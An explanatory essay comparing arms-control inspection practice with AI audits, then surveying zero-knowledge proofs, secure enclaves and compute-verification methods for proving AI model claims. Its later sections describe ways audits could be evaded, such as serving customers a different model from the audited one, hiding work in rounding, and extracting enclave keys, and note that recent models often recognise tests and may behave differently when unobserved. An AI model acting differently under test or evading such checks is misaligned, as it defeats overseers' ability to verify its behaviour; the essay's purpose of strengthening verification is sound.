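A government cannot force a rival to open its missile bases the way a regulator can subpoena a company's records, so arms inspectors have had to work on terms the inspected side would accept. Over several decades, they have tried many ways of checking one claim without learning everything else about what they inspect, and some have failed badly.

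### When an inspection reveals too much

Rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though an agreement would save both of them money and each could prove it was complying by letting the other inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because an inspection that would catch cheating may also reveal how to attack the inspected base.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. In each round, the first state can pay a cost *k* for a chance *p* of getting a new weapon. If the attempt fails, the monitors detect it with probability *t*. *S* is what the deal saves the two sides by avoiding arming and conflict, and *G* is how much better off a successful cheat would be than one the other side caught and punished. Leaving out the model's small discount for later rounds, the first state will keep its promise if

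[*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)]*S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

The left side is the reward for compliance multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. If *S* is 10, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and *p* is 10% (all invented values), the monitors need to detect at least 44% of failed attempts.

A second condition limits how much the monitors can see. The monitoring state could use what it learns to attack or to arm more effectively, and the inspected state could expel the monitors and start arming. If these two options together are worth more than the deal, one side will break it. More openness makes the monitoring state's option more valuable, so the inspected state can safely allow only a limited amount of monitoring. If that limit is below the minimum needed to deter cheating, no agreement is possible.

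Suppose factory visits would detect 30% of attempts to cheat. Adding visits to military bases would raise this to 60% but show the inspectors how to destroy the bases. Neither arrangement works, because the first detects too little and the second reveals too much. A sensor at the factory gate that raised detection to 50% without revealing anything about the bases would make a deal possible. The model implies that if openness were never dangerous, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could keep admitting inspectors until they were sure to detect any cheating.

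The history fits this model fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit aircraft, since a civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers, and Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed its low military stocks. But in the model, both rivals would gain from a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that governments must first be open to one. An AI company that doesn't want an audit for other reasons can still cite its secrets, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether secrecy is its real concern.

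### Covers, serial numbers and surprise visits

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows how negotiators can allow inspections while limiting what they reveal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed opening a single missile factory and devised a sensor for the exit that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Both governments came to see the risk as small and signed the treaty.

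*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes teams of 30 inspectors who lived beside a few missile factories. They watched the fences and measured or X-rayed large objects leaving the factories, but never went inside.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, relied on counting:

1. Each government told the other where its missiles, launchers and bombers were, and reported changes. Serial numbers made it harder to pass off one missile as another.
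2. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. They arrived at short notice and named the site only after landing.
3. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check.
4. The hosts opened its front end with soft covers over the warheads. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declaration.

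The covers hid the warheads' design, so the inspectors couldn't confirm that each object was a real warhead. They didn't need to, because the treaty set a maximum number of warheads and a fake would only have counted toward the owner's total. Inspectors under a treaty on dismantling warheads would need to tell real ones from fakes, and researchers have proposed zero-knowledge checks for that purpose.

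The two governments shared detailed data with each other, but the public saw little more than totals. This secrecy did less harm than it would in an AI audit because each government had the other's full data and more reason than anyone else to look for lies in it.

Across the three American-Russian treaties with extensive inspections, Baker found only one government allegation of a serious secret violation, involving a banned type of Russian missile. This is encouraging but weak evidence that inspections work, because they are hardly tested if nobody tries to cheat.

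Good inspection methods also couldn't keep New START in force. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no limit on US and Russian long-range weapons (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Talks on a replacement still hadn't begun in late September, when a Kremlin spokesman complained about the delay (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). An AI company that gives auditors access voluntarily can end it just as easily.

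### Shrouds and random choices

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member that suspects another of cheating request a "challenge inspection" of almost any site. The host can't simply refuse, but it can use managed access, a set of rules for hiding things unrelated to the suspicion.

Under these rules, the hosts can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, so that the inspectors don't learn the recipe for a legal product. They can also ask for random selective access, in which the inspectors enter only a set number or share of the buildings but choose which ones, so that the hosts can't steer them away from incriminating buildings.

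If the hosts hide something, they must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it isn't evidence of a violation. This duty is the most useful part of managed access for AI audits. AI companies' redaction rights usually let them withhold material without offering a substitute. Under a managed-access rule, a company that wouldn't show an auditor its training methods might let the auditor choose 50 experiments at random from a complete list and read their records with the most valuable lines covered. A program could then search the covered lines for something specific, such as training on the auditor's test questions, and report only yes or no.

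Nobody knows how well challenge inspections would work against a member determined to cheat, because no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations. Governments may also have thought that accusing another member would do them more harm than good.

### Private files and published conclusions

Most countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to make a bomb. They declare how much material they have and where it is, and IAEA inspectors compare these declarations with what they find. The inspectors also use seals that show tampering and cameras that monitor stored material between visits.

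According to Baker, the agency typically inspects material every 1, 3 or 12 months, depending on how quickly someone could turn it into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, it takes enough samples to have a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. If someone has taken material from 5% of the containers in a very large store, checking 45 containers at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of those, and checking 59 gives a 95% chance.

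The agency keeps data about individual facilities confidential. In 1998 it reported that it had handled a large amount of information since 1970 with no substantiated case of improper disclosure, though Iran has since accused it of leaks. Each year it publishes conclusions about states, worded according to the access it has.

For a state that has accepted only the basic agreement, the IAEA concludes at most that the *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state has also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to many more places, the agency can conclude that *all* of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It draws this stronger conclusion only after finishing its search for undeclared material and activities. For 2021, it reported that this search was still unfinished in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements.

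AI auditors could easily copy this system. They would use fixed phrases to show readers how much they had checked, much like the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, and would publish "we have not yet been able to reach a conclusion" as an ordinary result. The IAEA can also report a state for failing to let it verify compliance, without having to prove that the state cheated.

The public can't check the agency's conclusions against its files, but governments with satellites and spies can check some of them against their own information, and many of those governments distrust the inspected state. Few AI audits have a reader who distrusts the developer and has independent information to check the findings against.

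### What the inspectors weren't looking for

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to facilities that IAEA inspectors visited. The inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared but had little power to look for anything else. Iraq came close to making a bomb before the war exposed the programme.

Negotiators had left this gap in the basic agreements partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret sites, and partly because governments wouldn't accept inspectors with broad search powers. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the basic agreements without the IAEA noticing at the time. After the failure in Iraq, the agency developed the Additional Protocol and began using powers it had neglected. Baker considers the protocol largely successful but notes that few states have tested it.

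An audit limited to an agreed list of systems has the same weakness. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI, for example, had to leave out incidents during earlier training. Their conclusions could be correct and still miss a more serious problem outside that scope. Closer scrutiny of the listed systems wouldn't fix this, so the auditor needs a right to ask about unlisted systems and a way to learn about them. The IAEA gets most of its leads on undeclared sites from intelligence agencies, while an AI auditor would probably depend on employees who are willing to talk.

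### Spies among the inspectors

After the war, the UN sent a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's remaining weapons. Drawing on earlier research, Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's military.

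Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear the inspectors even when he had no weapons to hide. His palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but inspecting them would have revealed how his guards protected him. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which was understandable because Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years. But Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, as investigators confirmed after the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the war, if openness hadn't endangered the regime, though this can't be proved. Others have argued that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons, but Coe and Vaynman cite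 research that found no evidence for this.

In Iraq, the inspected side had a real reason to deny access but couldn't easily explain it to people it regarded as spies. An auditor could therefore misread a refusal by following Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to assume the worst when a company denies access without a good reason. Before drawing a conclusion, an auditor should ask what the company is afraid of revealing and offer to check the point another way. If the company rejects every alternative, its refusal is much stronger evidence against it.

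In 1999 the UN replaced the commission, which had relied heavily on staff lent by governments, with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees. To address AI companies' fear that evaluators will take secrets to a competitor, audit teams should likewise exclude anyone with another employer that could use what they learn. Auditors also need separate precautions against theft of the secrets they hold.

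### A protocol that failed partly over trade secrets

The 1975 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system. By 2001, negotiators had spent six years drafting a protocol that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger commercial secrets and biodefence work.

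If both objections were right, the protocol failed each of Coe and Vaynman's conditions. Other disputes contributed, including one over export controls. But *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) to explain why the technology made the politics harder. A missile silo is large, fixed and has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a factory that uses valuable commercial methods.

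Chemical inspectors have an easier job than biological inspectors because they can often test for a particular substance and ignore the rest of the plant. A biological inspector may find a microbe that is legal to grow for a vaccine but not for a weapon, and then has to judge what the owner intends. An AI model that finds security flaws raises the same difficulty, since its owner can use it to repair software or to attack it. Auditors will therefore need records of what a company does with a model as well as tests of what the model can do.

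### Data centres are easier to count than models

Baker wrote the 2023 comparison mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. Baker was cautiously optimistic about one kind of agreement, limits on training runs that use very large numbers of specialised chips, and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking such limits would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors had managed. That preparation is demanding, however, because it includes developing ways to check how chips are used without exposing private data.

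| Practice in arms control | Possible equivalent in AI | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|
| **Serial numbers on missiles** | Serial numbers on chips, and a digital fingerprint for each model | A fingerprint can't show that no other copy of the model exists |
| **Covers over warheads** | Covered lines in a training record | The covered lines may contain the violation |
| **Random choice of missiles or buildings** | Random choice of experiments or transcripts | One rare transcript may matter more than thousands of others |
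| **Swabs for nuclear particles** | None that Baker could identify | Copying or running a model leaves no such trace |

Model weights, unlike missiles, can be in several places at once, and copying them leaves the original unchanged. An auditor who finds a model where the company said it would be therefore learns nothing about other copies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a similar point about proposals for an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA's authority rests on things inspectors can measure, such as centrifuges and traces of nuclear material, and an AI agency modeled on it would be much weaker if it had nothing to measure.

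Chips and data centres can provide some of those measurements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They propose six largely independent ways to do both:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
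- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three could start soon, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep it secret. The technical methods still need a lot of research, and until that is done, a determined state could probably get around them. Even a finished system might miss smaller projects, because it covers computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that AI research needs relatively few chips.

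Sampling of the kind used in arms inspections is also better suited to checking computing hardware than model behaviour. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit only the largest data centres and check randomly chosen racks of chips for tampering. This resembles random selective access and would work well against widespread cheating. But to have a 90% chance of finding at least one case of sabotage that appears in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts, an auditor would need to check about 2,300 randomly chosen transcripts, compared with 45 containers in the nuclear example.

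Daley notes that even summary data from chip records could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, especially when a rival combines it with satellite images and job advertisements. Better AI would help inspectors find violations, but also infer things they weren't supposed to learn. The inspected state might respond by sharing less, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead the other side to demand more access. Daley wants inspectors to use channels that separate the answer to the agreed question from other information, and to let the inspected side audit what they collected and kept. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make rules credible without exposing secrets.

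AI inspectors may also have less time to detect cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. The country that is behind would need 12 months to secretly catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months after two years. The monitoring needed to deter cheating therefore becomes more expensive, and in the paper's main example the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

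These figures come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts. The model counts only the money and effort spent on monitoring, not the danger of revealing secrets, so the real limit could come sooner. The IAEA sets how often it visits by how fast a state could build a bomb, which suggests a similar rule for AI audits. Yearly visits are too infrequent if a company can train and start using a dangerous model in four months.

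### Who the inspector answers to

Science alone can't settle how much checking is enough. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance.

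In that dispute, each side expected the other's inspectors to look for violations as hard as they could. The same was true under New START, where Americans counted Russian warheads and Russians counted American ones. The main danger was that inspectors would learn too much, so negotiators concentrated on covers, escorts and limits on where inspectors could go. Nobody worried that an inspector would go easy on the hosts to be invited back.

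An AI auditor often depends on the company for access and sometimes for payment, so leniency is a more serious danger than spying. The precautions arms inspectors use during a visit still suit AI audits well, because they protect secrets whoever the inspector works for. Keeping the results private afterwards is harder to justify. New START did not need a public report because a suspicious rival already had the data, whereas the full report of a confidential AI audit may go only to the company's own board.

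Under an agreement between the United States and China, each country would have a rival with reason to doubt its claims, as in arms inspections. The most demanding assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose is meant for that case. In ordinary company audits, a regulator or a second evaluator that the company didn't choose would have to question the company's claims. The Illinois law adopts only part of the arms inspectors' approach, because it protects a company's records during the audit but doesn't guarantee officials the full report.

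## Proving a claim without revealing the model

New START's inspectors couldn't tell whether the covered objects they counted were real warheads. An ordinary measurement could have settled the question, but it would also have revealed the warheads' design. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston described a way to check without revealing it. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Researchers have since built zero-knowledge proofs for AI models.

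### Comparing warheads without measuring them

The method compares an item with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors chose it at random from a deployed missile. A machine fires neutrons through the item, and detectors behind it count how many get through. The inspectors mustn't see these counts, because the counts depend on the shapes and materials inside the item.

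Before the measurement, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead should bring every detector to the same total. In the table's invented example, that total is 1,000.

| Detector | Secret preload | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| **Middle** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,200 |
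| **Right** | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

The inspectors see only the totals, which are 1,000 at every detector for a genuine warhead, whatever its design, so they learn nothing about the design. The fake gives 1,200 in the middle. Random variation typically changes a count of 1,000 by about 32 (its square root), so a difference of 200 is far too large to be chance. The host gives the preloads the same kind of random variation, because otherwise the amount of variation in the totals could reveal the design.

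A dishonest host could prepare a special set of detectors for the fake, with 600 in the middle instead of 800. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which goes with the template and which with the item. If the special set goes with the template, the middle totals are 800 for the template and 1,200 for the fake. A cheating host has a 50% chance of being caught each round, so its chance of getting through ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

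The 2014 paper tested the method in computer simulations, and a 2016 experiment by Philippe and colleagues used metal cubes in place of warheads. The method works only if the template is genuine, because a fake warhead would pass when compared with an identical fake. Proofs about AI models have a similar weakness, because the company could start with the wrong model.

### How a company can prove what its model did

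A company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to a model. This is a short fingerprint calculated from all the model's weights, and it should be practically impossible to find a different model with the same fingerprint, even one that differs by a single weight. The company mixes random numbers into the calculation so that nobody can use the fingerprint to test guesses about the weights. It can then keep the weights secret, but it can't later switch to another model and claim it is the same one.

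The company then runs the model on a test question and records every step of the calculation. Software turns this record into a polynomial, an expression such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. A wrong step produces a different polynomial from the one the rules require. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the degree is 1,000 and the checker picks one of about 2 billion points at random, a false calculation has less than one chance in 2 million of passing. The checker can therefore test a few values instead of repeating the calculation.

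Before revealing those values, the company adds random numbers that hide the weights, much as the preloads hide the neutron counts. To prove a test score, it extends the proof to cover the list of questions and the scoring rule.

Such a proof would prevent the cheating that Goyal and colleagues simulated, in which a developer reports the model's response to a different input. The proof ties each response to its input, so the auditor can rule out a swap without access to the model's internals.

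### From small classifiers to 400 billion parameters

*Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) showed how a company could prove a model's test results without revealing its weights. Users could later challenge the company to prove that an answer came from the same model. The method worked for many types of model, but only small ones.

ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented the same year, also covered training. A company would commit to its training data and weights, then prove that training on the data had produced the weights. It could then answer an auditor's question about the data, such as whether the data included certain copyrighted images, and prove that the answer was correct. The researchers demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Another 2024 system, zkLLM, could prove in under 15 minutes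 that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given response.

By late 2026, these results were well out of date. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). The only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). At the speeds given in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), FlashProve needs about a minute for a single request of similar length, and it is much faster when it handles several requests together.

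Two other systems appeared in November. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one that can prove much longer replies from smaller models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes one that would work with AI models as companies normally run them. Despite its name, *FlashProve-Next* is separate from Anthropic's project.

| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
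| **FlashProve** | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 220 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 19 MB per request | Yes |
| **Sable** | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| **FlashProve-Next** | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds for one proof | 8 MB | Meant to, but the argument for the fastest version is incomplete |

FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and then covers roughly 16 million requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving a reply takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors.

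These speeds are good enough for some audits. Suppose an auditor wants proof of a model's score on 500 multiple-choice questions, each up to 1,024 tokens long. FlashProve could produce the proofs in about 80 minutes on one GPU. The proofs would total about 9.4 GB, and the auditor could check them in under two and a half hours.

Multiple-choice tests also suit FlashProve because, as Solberg explains, each proof normally covers only one token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve can't check the random choices models usually make between likely tokens, and if a company cuts a reply short, the proof shows only the shortened reply. Its limit of 1,024 tokens also rules out the long tasks auditors use to study AI agents.

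Sable covers a whole reply, including the random choices made in generating it, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 proofs could reveal all its weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, which auditors can already run themselves if they have the hardware.

An auditor also has to trust the proof software. FlashProve's developers wrote machine-checked proofs that its protocol is secure, partly because Anthropic's Claude helped build the system. But Pogorelec notes that the developers don't promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the working code all match. Anthropic, which calls the work "intermediate progress", has published the code, so outsiders can look for differences.

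### The model in the proof and the model on sale

FlashProve and Sable both prove calculations in whole numbers, whereas companies normally run models with rounded decimals. The rounding can depend on the chip and on how many requests it handles at once, so the same model may give slightly different results each time. The developers convert the model to whole-number arithmetic so that they can prove the calculation exactly, but the conversion changes some of the model's answers.

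Solberg reports that FlashProve's first-choice token differed from the original model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, a 20-token reply would match the original model's completely about 24% of the time (0.932²⁰) if the differences were independent. Sable's conversion changed the first choice more often, at 13.7% of positions for Qwen2.5. But two newer Qwen models converted by Sable scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

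The converted model may therefore be nearly as capable as the original but respond differently to a particular dangerous request. A company could avoid the problem by serving customers the converted version. Otherwise, the auditor has to show that the two versions behave alike on the questions that matter.

Song tries to avoid conversion. A company would run its usual software and record the results, then prove that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation were correct to within normal rounding error. If at least half the work were wrong, each check would have at least a 50% chance of finding an error, so the chance of passing all 105 checks would be at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even a company that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever passing.

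With this design, a company could do slightly less than half the work wrongly, or replace slightly less than half of a reply's tokens, and still be sure of passing. Lowering this limit to 10% would require 691 checks instead of 105, and proofs would take about 6.6 times as much computation. The design could catch a company that used a much cheaper model for a whole reply, but it offers little protection against changes to a few important words.

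### Running a secret test on a secret model

A zero-knowledge proof protects the company's weights but not the auditor's questions, because the company has to run the model on them. A secure enclave can protect both. It is a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted and hidden from the machine's owner. A test could work like this:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test and release only the score.
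2. The enclave loads the program. The chip calculates the program's fingerprint and signs it with a key from the manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the signature and the fingerprint, then send the enclave the encrypted weights and questions, along with the keys to decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test, signs the score and deletes everything else.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) presents a prototype that ran standard tests on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 without requiring the model's owner and the auditor to trust each other. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and public biology questions in place of real secrets. It showed that a government tester and an AI company could agree on the procedure, but not that either would trust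 it with a frontier model or classified questions.

OpenMined has also worked with LinkedIn and Dailymotion to let outside researchers study data about recommendation algorithms without receiving the data. The researchers wrote their analysis code using mock data, and the company ran the approved code on the real data. This protects the data, but the researchers have to trust the company to run their code correctly unless the company also uses an enclave or a proof.

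Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs because the chip runs the model almost normally. Zhu and colleagues benchmarked Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and found that enclave protection slowed most language-model requests by less than 7%. An enclave can also run a frontier model without converting it to whole numbers.

The drawback is that both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it promises for the H100. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from servers with Intel and AMD enclaves. An attacker with those keys could make an unprotected machine appear secure, and the researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's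 protection.

This matters more for audits than for ordinary cloud computing, because the company being audited often has the machine in its own building. It would be safer to run the test at a neutral site, on a machine both sides have inspected and sealed. The auditor would then rely partly on guards and tamper-evident seals, as arms inspectors do.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Proofs and enclaves can largely remove the conflict between secrecy and verification when a claim is about one precise calculation, but most safety claims are much broader.

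A company can prove that its model refused 98% of a list of dangerous requests even if the requests were too easy or the model had seen them in training. Cryptography can't show whether a test measures the right danger, so someone still has to judge the test.

A proof also doesn't show that the committed model is the only one in use. A company could prove its answers to an auditor with a safe model and serve customers a different one. To detect this, customers could demand proofs for randomly chosen replies and check them against the same fingerprint the auditor used. If 1% of replies came from another model, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a proof takes 72 times as much computation as a normal reply, proving one reply in every 1,000 would add about 7% to the company's computation. The checks work only if the company doesn't know which replies it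 will have to prove until it has sent them.

Customers can't do this for models that the company uses only internally. An embedded evaluator could calculate the fingerprint from the weights that staff actually use, then publish it. Later proofs would refer to a model that an outsider had identified, and the weights would stay private.

The model may also behave differently when nobody is testing it, and recent models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 often consider whether they are being tested. Even a perfect proof would show only that the model gave the recorded answers, including any it gave because it recognised the test. Auditors need disguised tests or records of real use to learn whether the model behaves the same way outside tests.

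A proof about a model also cannot show that staff follow the company's procedures. A company can commit to its decision logs each day, which would stop it from rewriting them after an accident. But the logs could have been false from the start, or staff could have made the important decision in an unrecorded conversation. Auditors will still need to interview people and protect whistleblowers.

These methods also require the auditor to know in advance what to ask. The investigators at OpenAI corrected a mistake about an agent's name only because they could go back and examine more data. They could not have made that correction if an enclave had released a single score and deleted the transcripts. Companies and auditors could agree to keep encrypted transcripts and let the auditor request a closer look, but someone would then have to see some of the secret material.

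### Claims about computing hardware

According to Razzaq, the uses Anthropic suggests for FlashProve include helping regulators confirm that a company's chips are serving customers instead of training a new model. This could support an agreement to slow AI development. However, a proof shows only that someone did a calculation, not which chip did it. Song states this limit explicitly for FlashProve-Next, whose proofs show that the company has a valid record of the calculation.

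A regulator would therefore need to combine proofs with compute accounting. Suppose a data centre could produce 100 million tokens an hour and the company can account for 70 million. The other 30% of its capacity may have been idle or used to train a model. Power measurements could help distinguish the two, but a company might also hide extra work among its normal requests or in parts of the calculation that inspectors attribute to rounding.

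A chip's location is simpler to check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the key is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Delays can only make the chip seem farther away. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country its chips were in.

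Checking how a company trained a model is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The company would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that each one matched a point in a declared run. They could then rerun short parts of it on trusted computers to check that the record was accurate.

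Rounding also complicates repeating the work, because an honest second attempt may not give exactly the same numbers. Some software makes the results repeatable, but one version reduced a model's speed by about 20%. If inspectors accept small differences instead, they leave a little room for hidden work.

With zero-knowledge proofs, a company could prove claims about a training run without showing inspectors the training record. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, describes research on proving how much computing power a training run used. It also suggests that proving a frontier model's replies as it produces them is becoming plausible in the next few years. Training is a much larger calculation than a single reply, so proving it has to cost far less in proportion. A frontier company might accept an extra cost of a few percent, but not 70 times the cost of the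 run.

| Claim | Method | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **This model produced this reply** | Zero-knowledge proof | Working prototypes, with high costs and short replies for the largest models |
| **This program produced this score** | Secure enclave | Chips on sale, but vulnerable to physical attacks |
| **This chip is in the declared region** | Timed, signed signals | Early software |
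| **These chips worked only on declared training runs** | Stored fingerprints and repeated samples | Research |
| **This run stayed below a computing limit** | Zero-knowledge proof of training | Early research for frontier models |

These gaps help explain why Brundage and colleagues consider their two highest assurance levels not yet feasible. Even if every method in the table worked perfectly, a company or government could still train a model on chips it had never declared.
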